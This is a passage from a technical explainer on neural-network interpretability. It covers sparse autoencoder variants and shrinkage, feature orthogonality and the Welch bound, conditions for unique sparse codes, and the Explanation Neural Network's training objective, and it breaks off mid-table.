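The derivative is $-2(3-a) + \lambda$, which is zero at $a = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best value is 2.5, which adds 0.25 in squared error but lowers the penalty by 0.5. The SAE understates every feature stronger than $\lambda/2$ by that same amount and sets weaker ones to zero. Researchers call this understatement shrinkage. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, shrinkage need not make the code sparser, since a feature at 2.5 counts as active just as a feature at 3 does.

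Penalizing the number of active features would avoid the problem. If an active feature added a fixed penalty of 1, the total would be 1 at $a = 3$ and 9 at $a = 0$, so the best value would be exactly 3.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) measures shrinkage by finding the number $\gamma$ that gives the smallest error when every reconstruction is divided by it. An SAE without shrinkage has a $\gamma$ of 1, and the example above has one of 2.5/3, or 0.83. The measured values were about 0.98 for SAEs on a chess model and 0.80 for SAEs on an Othello model.

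In a different test, Gao and colleagues fixed which features were active on each input, then searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in SAEs trained with L1 but not in TopK SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a small synthetic network, where the values rose by 22.5% with L1 and stayed within 0.1% with TopK. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, correcting the values closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two types of SAE. L1 training therefore does harm beyond shrinkage, for example by selecting worse features or learning worse directions.

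Two remedies keep a penalty on feature values but change how it works. A Gated SAE has one path in its encoder that decides which features are active and another that estimates their values. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the L1 penalty applies only to the first path. The other remedy, p-annealing, replaces $|c_i|$ with $|c_i|^p$ and lowers $p$ towards zero during training. At $p = 0.1$, a value of 3 adds 1.12 to the penalty and a value of 0.1 adds 0.79, so the penalty is already close to a count of active features. Brzozowski and Chung found that p-annealing left about 27% of the 4,096 features dead in a dictionary for Pythia-160M. The share fell to near zero when they also constrained each feature's encoder weights to match its direction, so that their dot product was always 1.

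The encoder of a TopK SAE computes a candidate value for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest, and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose L0 directly. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty to shrink the values that are kept. But a feature that is never among the $k$ largest receives no training signal. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features become dead this way. They reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4, by starting each feature's encoder weights equal to its direction and by training dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed.

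TopK also gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how many are needed. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so a token can have more or fewer than $k$ active features. After training, they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold so that a token's features don't depend on which other tokens are in the batch. The threshold is the smallest value kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

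JumpReLU SAEs use a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature from the start. A candidate value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains these thresholds with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature. A small change in a threshold rarely affects any given input, but over many inputs it switches the feature on or off for some of them, so the *average* objective changes smoothly. The paper estimates the slope of this average from inputs whose candidate values lie very close to the threshold. Training raises the threshold if these borderline activations improve the reconstruction by less than $\lambda$, and lowers it if the improvement is greater.

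The following invented example has two tokens and four features.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate values | 9, 8, 7, 1 | 3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 |
| ReLU, with the encoder's offset lowered by 2 | 7, 6, 5, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 9, 8, 0, 0 | 3, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | 9, 8, 7, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 2 | 9, 8, 7, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

A ReLU SAE can remove the weak values only by lowering the strong ones too. TopK drops a value of 7 from the first token but keeps a value of 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK and JumpReLU give the same result here, but JumpReLU could set different thresholds for different features. The disadvantage of JumpReLU is that researchers usually have to train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ to get the L0 they want.

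On GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK gave better reconstructions and raised the model's loss less than either TopK or JumpReLU. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK again had the lowest reconstruction error, but JumpReLU raised the loss less with 32 or 64 active features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B. At the same L0, Gated SAEs raised the model's loss more than JumpReLU SAEs did, but human raters judged the features of all three types about equally interpretable.

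### Does a short code make a good explanation?

The most direct argument for sparsity is that people can read a short list more easily than a long one. But L0, the number of active features, is an imperfect measure of length. Picking out one feature from 16,384 takes 14 bits (yes-or-no choices), while picking one from 16.8 million takes 24. With simple numbering, 40 active features from the smaller dictionary take 560 bits to name, and 24 from the larger one take 576, even though the second list has a much lower L0. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes minimising the length of the whole description instead, and finds cases where this gives a different result from minimising L0. It also requires that people be able to interpret each feature without knowing the values of the others.

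Short codes are not always easier to understand either. Gao and colleagues tried to describe features by simple patterns of tokens, which worked best for large dictionaries with few active features. They also searched for single features that matched 61 known distinctions, such as positive and negative sentiment. The matches improved and then worsened as they allowed more active features, so the shortest codes were not the best at isolating familiar concepts.

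Optimizing for sparsity can favor the wrong features. Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together at strength 1. Representing them separately takes two active features, with an L1 penalty of 2. A single merged feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation just as well, with an L1 penalty of 1.41. The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that this can happen even when the features sometimes occur apart, provided they occur together often enough. Its example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which could be a merger of separate features for "the" and "mathematical prose". The researchers had suggested that the network might really represent such fine distinctions. The feature's activations alone can't settle this, because it would be active on the same tokens either way.

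### Are few causes present at once?

A second argument is that any one text involves few concepts, which is the intuition behind overcomplete dictionaries. The training methods build in different versions of this assumption. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK corresponds to assuming that every input has the same number of active features, and BatchTopK to assuming only that the average is fixed. When Bussmann and colleagues stopped fixing the number for each token, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with the fewest features were the marker that opens a text, which contains little information. This is evidence against a fixed number per token, although the features counted are learned ones rather than the network's actual causes.

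Some features are active much of the time. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of about 131,000 features were active on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most 79 features, but that many would add at least about eight to L0. These features also tended to be less interpretable than others. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found evidence that such features reflect something in the network. When they removed the directions these features occupied and retrained the SAE, few new frequently active features appeared. The features also tended to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. SAE features cannot be negative, so an SAE needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A single signal that is always present can therefore appear as two features, each active only part of the time.

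At the other extreme, a feature may be so rare that it describes only a few training examples. L0 can't be used to detect this, because it fixes the average rate of activity but not how that activity is divided among features. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three types of SAE, each with an L0 of 32. The median feature was active on 0.24% of tokens in one type, 0.43% in another and 1.10% in the third. Some older autoencoders controlled this rate directly. According to *Representation Learning* (2012), the training methods in several papers pushed each feature's average value towards a small target, such as 0.05. This limits how active a feature is across inputs, rather than how many features are active on one input.

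### Can sparsity identify the right code?

An overcomplete dictionary can produce the same activation vector from many different codes, and sparsity may be able to single one out. In Shi and colleagues' example, three directions at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero, so the codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) give the same activation vector. If only one feature can be active, the code must be (2, 0, 0).

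Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active features, gave the same vector. Their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and the decoder would map it to zero. This cannot happen if every set of $2k$ or fewer feature directions is linearly independent, so each such code is then unique. Low coherence is one way to guarantee this. Mendoza-Smith proved a similar result for sparse feature directions that are spread over enough different neurons. The proof assumes activation vectors without noise, and he says it does not show that the result holds for the SAEs in his experiments.

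Even if only one sparse code fits, the encoder may not find it. Mendoza-Smith replaced the trained encoder with a slower search that adds one feature at a time and recalculates all the values after each addition. With the same seven-entry directions and the same number of active features, the loss recovered rose from 83% to 90% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 61% to 73% on Llama-3.2-1B.

Uniqueness also depends on having the right dictionary, which researchers can check only when they know the true features. Bal's synthetic network represented 22 known features, each present 5% of the time, in eight dimensions. Bal counted a feature as found if some direction in the SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign. With 13 SAE features active at once, the SAE found 11% of the true features. With four active, it found all of them, although its reconstruction error was about 34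 times higher. Eight independent directions are enough to build any vector in eight dimensions, so a limit of 13 hardly restricts the code. The result supports using sparsity to find the right directions, at least when few true features are present at once. But a matching direction did not guarantee a working feature. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matches were never active when the true feature was present.

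## What does it mean for features to be orthogonal, and how many can be?

Researchers use "orthogonal", "disentangled" and "independent" to describe at least five properties of features, and a pair of features can have some of these properties without the others.

Strictly, features are orthogonal when their directions are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Researchers can check this from the dictionary alone, without running the network. They usually summarize a whole dictionary by its coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantity quasi-orthogonality.

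Two features are *uncorrelated* over a dataset if there is no linear trend between their values. They are *statistically independent* if the value of one gives no information about the other, which is a stronger condition. Suppose feature 1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and feature 2 is 1 when feature 1 is 1 and 0 otherwise. The features are uncorrelated but not independent, because the value of feature 1 determines the value of feature 2.

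Features can also have *non-overlapping heatmaps*. A feature's heatmap marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that contributed to a prediction through that feature. Finally, two features are *independent under intervention* if changing one doesn't change the other's value or its effect on the output.

The angle between two features' directions doesn't determine how often the features occur together, as two invented pairs from a bird classifier show. In the first pair, "beak" has the direction (1, 0) and "tail" has the orthogonal direction (0, 1), but both have the value 1 on the same 10% of images. In the second pair, "red forehead" has the direction (1, 0) and "yellow forehead" has (0.96, 0.28), only 16 degrees away. Each has the value 1 on 10% of images, but never on the same image.

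| | Beak and tail | Red and yellow forehead |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of directions | 0 | 0.96 |
| Correlation of values | 1 | −0.11 |
| Statistically independent | No | No |
| Heatmaps | Different parts of the bird | The same part, in different images |
| Change in a reading along the second direction if the first feature rises by 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

The beak and tail features are perpendicular, but a single feature could replace both on these images. Neither forehead feature can replace the other, even though the two are almost parallel. They never occur together, so the activation vector is always (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) or (0, 0), and we can tell which feature, if either, is present.

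### Reading a feature and changing it

Reading along the direction (1, 0) would still barely distinguish the two foreheads, because it gives 1 for red and 0.96 for yellow. But a feature can be read along a direction other than its own. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to the activations from the *probe* vector that recovers its value. The probe (1, −3.43) gives 1 for a red forehead and 0 for a yellow one, and the probe (0, 3.57) does the reverse.

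Garg and colleagues show that, to limit interference, each feature's direction needs to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' probes. An SAE keeps the directions in its decoder and the probes in its encoder, so features with similar directions don't necessarily interfere. The drawback is that the readings are more sensitive to noise. Both probes here are 3.57 units long, so random noise in the activations disturbs the readings 3.57 times as much as it would with perpendicular directions and probes of length 1.

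Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse interventions under the simpler assumption that the model reads each feature along its own direction. Raising feature $i$ by $\delta$ then changes the reading of every other feature $j$ by $\delta\, d_i \cdot d_j$, and the squares of these changes add up to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

They prove that the average squared cosine similarity in the dictionary limits how much the output can differ, on average, from the output the edit was meant to produce. Their proof treats the output as a softmax of a linear function of the readings, but later layers in a real network can also combine features. If a later neuron responds only when a beak and a tail are both present, deleting the beak feature also cancels the tail feature's effect, even though their directions are perpendicular.

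A dictionary with low average overlap can also contain a few very similar pairs of directions. Miller and colleagues illustrate their result with 12 directions in eight dimensions. Their dictionary with the lowest average overlap had a mean squared cosine similarity of 0.071, compared with 0.138 for random directions, and edits to it caused smaller errors. It consists of eight perpendicular directions and four more that lie between neighbouring pairs of them. Two of those four are only 18 degrees from one of the perpendicular directions or its opposite, so the dictionary's coherence is 0.95.

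### Angles depend on the inner product

Cosine similarity uses the ordinary dot product, and for a language model this choice is partly arbitrary, because of the invertible changes of axes that Elhage and colleagues described. The last layer holds a vector $w_y$ for every token $y$, and the token's logit is $w_y \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation vector. Multiplying every activation vector by an invertible matrix $A$, and every token vector by the transpose of its inverse, leaves the logits the same:

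$$(A^{-\top} w_y) \cdot (A h) = w_y^\top A^{-1} A h = w_y \cdot h$$

But the angles between the activation vectors do change. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* that ordinary angles have no special status in the hidden layers either. The argument is weaker there than for the last layer, because most language models rescale the activation vector by its overall size before each block, and a general matrix $A$ would change the result.

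Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), proposed letting the meanings of concepts settle which directions count as perpendicular. Two concepts are *causally separable* if either can change without the other, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to. Their *causal inner product* is one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the token vectors:

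$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

This is the same as taking the ordinary dot product after *whitening* the vectors, which means transforming them so that the coordinates of the token vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Suppose, for example, that language lies along (1, 0) and gender along (0, 1) in the token vectors, and that the two vary independently over the vocabulary with a variance of 1. Now multiply every token vector by a matrix that leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), and adjust the activation vectors to compensate. The model's outputs are unchanged, but the two directions are now 45 degrees apart. The new covariance matrix and its inverse are

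$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0, so the concepts are perpendicular again. In the terms of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the causal inner product amounts to choosing one of the many matrices $A$ that leave the outputs unchanged. The calculation depends on separable concepts being uncorrelated over the vocabulary. If most of a model's words for women were French, the causal inner product would not make language and gender perpendicular.

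Hu and colleagues point out that the causal inner product concerns the token vectors, which are the same for every input, rather than the activations inside the model. For each hidden layer, they replace $\Sigma$ with the average of $xx^\top$ over 100,000 of that layer's activation vectors $x$. They tested this on the activation vectors of 128 people, places and other entities, in models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. The angles between these vectors centred close to 90 degrees under the new inner product, whereas under the ordinary dot product they centred well away from 90 in every model.

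This is weaker evidence for the new angles than it may seem. Activation vectors that share a large common component look similar under the ordinary dot product, and the new inner product shrinks any such component, whether or not the remaining angles mean anything. More usefully, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the pairs that were still very similar under this inner product were mostly related in meaning. Both results concern whole activation vectors, not feature directions.

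Arguing that features are orthogonal can be circular, because for any $m$ linearly independent directions in $m$ dimensions, some inner product makes them all perpendicular. Their orthogonality is evidence about the features only if the inner product is derived from something else, such as the covariance of the token vectors. No inner product can make more than $m$ directions all perpendicular.

### Exactly perpendicular features

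One way to get perpendicular features is to rotate the layer's axes. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, do this in image classifiers. They use a square matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and divide the columns into blocks $U_1, \dots, U_K$. Each block spans a subspace meant to hold one concept, so a "feature" here is a group of coordinates, $U_k^\top x$, rather than one number. Adding the parts together gives back the activation vector:

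$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k U_k^\top x = x$$

The substitution therefore doesn't change what the later layers receive or what the network outputs for any input, so a substitution test that includes all the subspaces can't fail.

Since every rotation has this property, something else has to determine which one to use. Chormai and colleagues use relevance, the part of the output score that an attribution method assigns to each subspace. For several common attribution methods, it takes the form

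$$R_k = (U_k^\top x) \cdot (U_k^\top c)$$

where the vector $c$ describes how the output responds to the activations. In the simplest method, $c$ is the gradient of the output. The relevances of all the subspaces add up to the relevance of the whole layer.

The first method, principal relevant component analysis, finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. This subspace is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average of $xc^\top + cx^\top$. In the two-neuron layer from the discussion of faithfulness, $x_1$ had most of the variance, but the later layers used only $x_2$. On the inputs where the answer is "yes", $x_2$ is 1 and the gradient of the "yes" logit is (0, 3). The averaged matrix then has a 6 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere, so this method selects $x_2$, whereas PCA would select $x_1$.

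Their second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides the layer into several subspaces. Its objective favours subspaces that are highly relevant to some images, and it penalises divisions in which one subspace has nearly all the relevance. Training starts from a random rotation matrix and alternates between improving the objective and making the matrix's columns perpendicular again. When they split a layer of the classifier VGG16 into four subspaces to explain the class "basketball", the heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

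To measure how well the heatmaps separate, Chormai and colleagues delete the most relevant image patches according to all four heatmaps at once and track how fast the network's output falls. Overlapping heatmaps mark the same patches, so other evidence stays in place. The score is an area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. On VGG16, with one attribution method, their subspaces scored 2.81. Subspaces trained the same way but without regard to the network's output scored 3.20, and random ones scored 4.07. All of these subspaces were exactly perpendicular, so the better separation came from the choice of rotation.

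If the activations are whitened, each subspace has one dimension and $c$ is replaced by $x$, then one version of the method's objective reduces to independent component analysis, a standard technique for finding statistically independent signals. Whitened activations are uncorrelated along *any* set of perpendicular axes, so requiring only perpendicular directions and uncorrelated values doesn't determine which rotation to use.

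Perpendicular subspaces can still mix concepts. For the class "carton", one subspace responded strongly to watermarks in Chinese characters, which VGG16 had learned to treat as a sign of a carton. Chormai and colleagues added such watermarks to a quarter of the images of other, similar objects. Because the subspace also carried evidence unrelated to watermarks, they subtracted only the above-average part of its relevance from the "carton" score. This raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

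The main drawback of exact orthogonality is that a layer can't have more features than dimensions, and it has fewer if each feature takes up several dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B the limit is 2,304 features per layer, far fewer than in a typical SAE dictionary.

### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit?

A larger dictionary must contain some overlap. Welch (1974) found a lower limit for it. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d$ greater than $m$, the coherence $\mu$ satisfies

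$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{d - m}{m(d-1)}}$$

To see why, write the cosine similarities of all pairs in a $d \times d$ matrix, with ones on the diagonal. Since the directions lie in $m$ dimensions, the matrix has at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, and these add up to $d$. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $m$ are equal, which gives $d^2/m$. This is also a lower limit for the sum of the squares of all the entries, and the diagonal accounts for $d$ of it. The other $d(d-1)$ entries therefore have an average square of at least

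$$\frac{d^2/m - d}{d(d-1)} = \frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}$$

and the largest can't be smaller than the average. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet the limit exactly, since the formula gives ½.

Miller and colleagues use an SAE with 65,536 features on the 2,304-dimensional activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B. For these numbers, the Welch bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{65{,}536 - 2{,}304}{2{,}304 \times 65{,}535}} \approx 0.0205$$

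This corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees, so the bound doesn't rule out a dictionary with 28 times as many directions as dimensions in which every pair is within about one degree of perpendicular. Only special arrangements reach the bound, and they don't exist for every combination of $d$ and $m$. Even randomly chosen directions would be fairly close to perpendicular. Among 65,536 of them in this space, the most similar pair would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13, or an angle of about 82 degrees.

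Trained dictionaries are often much more coherent than this. Lee and colleagues derive an upper bound from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving their distances. By their formula, a dictionary with a coherence of at most $\sqrt{20 \ln d / m}$ should always be possible. For the Gemma SAE, this bound is 0.31, far above the coherence of random directions. They report that pretrained SAE dictionaries often exceed the bound.

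A lack of room can't explain this, so the cause must lie in the data and in how SAEs learn from it. A network may represent related concepts, such as two colours of forehead, with similar directions. Concepts that often occur together can also lead an SAE to learn overlapping features.

Room for many directions is also not enough if many features are active at once, because their interference adds up. Garg and colleagues calculate the width $m$ a layer needs for linear probes to read any of $d$ features to within a fixed error when at most $k$ are active. Each overlap can then contribute only about $1/k$ of the permitted error. Random directions overlap by at most $\sqrt{\ln d / m}$, up to a constant factor, so $m$ has to grow in proportion to $k^2 \log d$. They prove that no arrangement of directions and probes allows a much smaller width.

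The number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer, but doubling the number active at once requires a layer roughly four times as wide. A decoder that searches for the best sparse code, instead of taking linear readings, needs a width of only about $k \log(d/k)$ for $k$ active features out of $d$. Adding an offset and an activation function to the probes, as in an SAE's encoder, does not significantly raise the number of features that fit.

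### When is there only one sparse code?

A classical result from Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2005), which Miller and colleagues restate, gives the coherence needed for a sparse code to be unique. Two different codes with at most $k$ active features each can't give the same activation vector if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

If they did, the decoder would map their difference $s$, with its $2k$ or fewer nonzero entries, to zero. Let $s_i$ be the largest entry of $s$, ignoring signs. The dot product of $d_i$ with the decoded vector is zero as well, so

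$$s_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} s_j \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The right side has at most $2k-1$ nonzero terms, each at most $\mu |s_i|$ in absolute value. The equation can therefore hold only if $(2k-1)\mu$ is at least 1, which the condition rules out.

For the three directions at 120 degrees, $\mu$ is ½, and the condition allows one active feature. If the Gemma dictionary reached the Welch limit, the right-hand side would be 24.9, and the condition would allow at most 24 active features. The SAE of Miller and colleagues has 20 active features per token, so it would satisfy the condition if its directions were that close to perpendicular. Many other SAEs have between 40 and 160, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them even with an ideal dictionary. The guarantee would cover four active features with random directions, and only two with a coherence of 0.31.

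A code that exceeds the limit can still be the unique sparsest one, because the condition covers the worst case, in which every relevant pair overlaps by the maximum amount and the values and signs make all the interference add up. Suppose 40 features are active at value 1 and every overlap is 0.0205 in size. A reading along the direction of an inactive feature would be 0.82 if all the overlaps had the same sign, but typically about 0.13 if the signs were random. The condition is also sensitive to outliers. A single pair of directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 reduces the guarantee to one active feature for the whole dictionary, even if every other pair is perpendicular.

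Finding the code in one step requires a stronger condition than the code being unique. Suppose an encoder reads each feature along its direction and applies a threshold. An inactive feature's reading can reach $\mu k$ times the strongest active value, and interference can lower an active feature's reading by up to $\mu(k-1)$ times that value. Hu and colleagues show that a threshold can always separate active from inactive features if the weakest active value is more than $\mu(2k-1)$ times the strongest. For the ideal Gemma dictionary, this guarantee requires the weakest active value to be at least 39% of the strongest when ten features are active, and 96% when 24 are.

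Hu and colleagues also propose a looser version of the uniqueness condition. It replaces the maximum overlap and the maximum number of active features with quantiles, such as the values that 90% of cases stay below. They then look for the highest quantile at which the condition still holds. With angles measured by their own inner product, this quantile averaged 68.2% for SAE features in two Gemma-2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.5% for neurons. The relaxed condition describes typical features but gives no guarantee for any given input, because two codes can still coincide through the overlapping features that the quantile leaves out.

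## How did the Explanation Neural Network train for all three at once?

Qi and colleagues introduced the Explanation Neural Network (XNN) in 2017. Their longer 2021 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* changed the training objective and added two studies with human participants.

The Explanation Neural Network (XNN) was designed to give explanations like those in a dictionary, where something is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak. Such an explanation gives only a few reasons, each a recognisable concept. The stated aims were faithfulness, orthogonality and *locality*, which means that each feature concerns a small region of the image. Sparsity was not one of these aims, but it comes from the small number of features and from a loss that lets the XNN rebuild only some of the layer's neurons.

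### From 4,096 neurons to five features

Qi and colleagues explained two VGG image classifiers, one that distinguishes 200 species of bird and one that recognises scenes, from which they chose ten kinds of room. An XNN takes the activation vector of a fully connected layer near the end of the network, which has 4,096 numbers in the bird classifier. Its encoder reduces these to 800 numbers, then 100, then five features. A surrogate readout multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to approximate the network's logit for one class. Every class has its own XNN, and the original network doesn't change.

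The target is the logit and not the probability, because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the others.

A feature's contribution to the imitated logit is its weight times its value. For one image of a European goldfinch, the two largest contributions were 63.1 and 15.2, and heatmaps of those two features highlighted the golden feathers and the red forehead. A person has to name the features, since training uses no labelled concepts. Qi and colleagues avoided labelled concepts so that the method could also work in fields such as early cancer detection, where a network may rely on patterns that experts have no words for.

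Only the last step of the XNN, a readout with five weights, is easy to follow. The encoder before it has about 3.4 million weights, and the explanation doesn't show how they turn neuron activations into a feature like "red forehead".

### The training objective

The XNN minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(v^\top E^{(i)} - \hat{y}^{(i)}\right)^2 \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\ln(1 + q\,Q_k) \;+\; \eta\,\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{l}\sum_{l' \neq l}\left(\frac{E_l \cdot E_{l'}}{\|E_l\|\,\|E_{l'}\|}\right)^2$$

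Here $M$ is the number of training images, $E^{(i)}$ holds the $n$ features for image $i$, $v$ holds the readout's weights, and $\hat{y}^{(i)}$ is the network's logit. The layer has $S$ neurons, and $Q_k$ is the average squared error when a decoder rebuilds neuron $k$ from the features. The list $E_l$ contains the values of feature $l$ on all $M$ images. The researchers choose $\beta$, $\eta$ and $q$.

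The first loss is for faithfulness. On its own, it would allow the XNN to use the logit as its only feature.

The second loss makes the features carry more than that by requiring them to rebuild part of the activation vector. Rebuilding all of it would fill the features with information that has no bearing on the class, so the loss uses a logarithm. This makes the penalty grow more slowly as a neuron's error increases, which allows some neurons to be left poorly rebuilt. With $q = 1$, a neuron with an error of 0.1 adds 0.095 to the sum, and one with an error of 9 adds 2.30, so an error 90 times larger adds a penalty only 24 times larger. A small reduction in an error of 0.1 also lowers the penalty nine times as much as the same reduction in an error of 9.

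The XNN therefore gets a lower penalty by rebuilding some neurons well and leaving others at their means. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 4, and the features can either rebuild one perfectly and leave the other at its mean, or capture half the variance of each. The errors are 0 and 4 in the first case and 2 and 2 in the second, so ordinary squared error totals 4 in both. The log penalty is $\ln 1 + \ln 5 = 1.61$ in the first case and $2 \ln 3 = 2.20$ in the second.

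Qi and colleagues call the resulting model a *sparse reconstruction autoencoder*. "Sparse" here means that only a few neurons have large reconstruction errors. Nothing limits how many of the five features are active on an image, so the model isn't a sparse autoencoder in the sense used for language models.

The log penalty doesn't depend on which neurons matter to the class. Qi and colleagues expect training to select the relevant ones because the same few features must also predict the logit, so any space used for irrelevant neurons should make that prediction worse.

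The third loss, the *pull-away term*, comes from work on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce synthetic data. It is the average squared cosine similarity between the features' lists of values, and it penalises features that are active on the same images. In the earlier bird example, the beak and tail features would receive the maximum penalty because they always occur together, while the red and yellow foreheads would receive none.

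The pull-away term penalizes cosine similarity, which differs from correlation because it doesn't subtract each feature's mean. If two independent features each equal 1 on a random half of the images and 0 on the rest, their correlation is zero but their cosine similarity across the images is 0.5. If each equals 1 on only 1% of the images, the cosine similarity is 0.01. So when features are never negative, the term also favours features that are rarely active.

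### Two ways to satisfy the objective badly

The reconstruction loss stops the logit from being the only feature, but one of the five features can still be a copy of it. Suppose the logit is $g + r$, where $g$ stands for golden feathers and $r$ for a red forehead, and that on two training images $g$ has the values (1, 0) and $r$ the values (0, 1). Replacing these features with their sum, (1, 1), and their difference, (1, −1), leaves all three losses unchanged. The sum is a copy of the logit, and the difference gets a weight of zero in the readout. The new lists of values are still perpendicular, and the decoder can recover $g$ and $r$ by adding or subtracting the new features and halving the result.

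This substitution works whenever the encoder's last step is a plain weighted sum, so that features can be negative. The first feature can be the imitated logit, and the rest can be combinations of the old features that are perpendicular to it and to one another. The pull-away loss is then zero, and the other two losses don't change. So for every good explanation, there is another that consists of the logit and four features with zero weight, and it scores as well or better on the objective. The trained XNNs that Qi and colleagues show spread the logit over several features, but the objective doesn't require this, so the spread must come from the way training proceeds.

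In the experiments, a single feature sometimes merged different concepts. One feature of the XNN for downy woodpeckers highlighted the red spot on the heads of males but stripes on the head and body of females, which have no red spot. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same group at Oregon State University, explains why the losses allow this. Suppose concept A is present in three images of a class and concept B in the other three, and either is enough to identify the class. A single feature that means "A or B" predicts the class perfectly and doesn't conflict with orthogonality. The retrospective reports that such mergers were common in the group's experiments and suggests adding a loss for the "purity" of a feature, though it says purity in a human sense is extremely difficult to measure automatically.

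### How Qi and colleagues scored the features

They used two imitation tests to score faithfulness. $F_{\text{reg}}$ is the average absolute difference between the imitated logit and the real one. $F_{\text{cls}}$ is how often the network's top answer stays the same when the imitated logit replaces the real one and the other classes' logits stay unchanged.

The other scores depend on heatmaps, which Qi and colleagues made with ExcitationBP, a method that traces a neuron's activity back to the pixels. To measure orthogonality, they calculate the matrix $P$ of correlations between the heatmaps of different features. Then

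$$O_1 = \|P\|_F - \sqrt{n}, \qquad O_2 = -\ln \det P$$

where $\|P\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Both scores are 0 if no two heatmaps correlate. With five features, $O_1$ can reach 2.76, when all the heatmaps are the same, while $O_2$ has no upper limit.

The locality score measures how a feature's heatmap is spread over the labelled parts of a bird. The dataset marks 15 parts with one pixel each, so Qi and colleagues assign every other pixel of the bird to the nearest mark and give it less weight the further away it is. A sixteenth "part" covers everything outside the box around the bird. If $s_p$ is the share of the heatmap on part $p$, the score is the entropy

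$$H = -\sum_p s_p \ln s_p$$

and $e^H$ is roughly the number of parts that the feature covers.

They compared the XNN with four other ways of obtaining features. The first is a plain neural network trained with only the faithfulness loss. The second is an autoencoder trained with the faithfulness loss and an ordinary squared-error loss for reconstructing every neuron. The third is an autoencoder trained with only the reconstruction loss. The fourth, Lasso, predicts the logit from a weighted sum of the layer's own neurons, with an L1 penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

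| | Birds: logit error | Birds: labels kept | Birds: $O_1$ | Rooms: logit error | Rooms: labels kept | Rooms: $O_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 0.166 | 99.99% | 0.66 | 1.03 | 94.8% | 0.23 |
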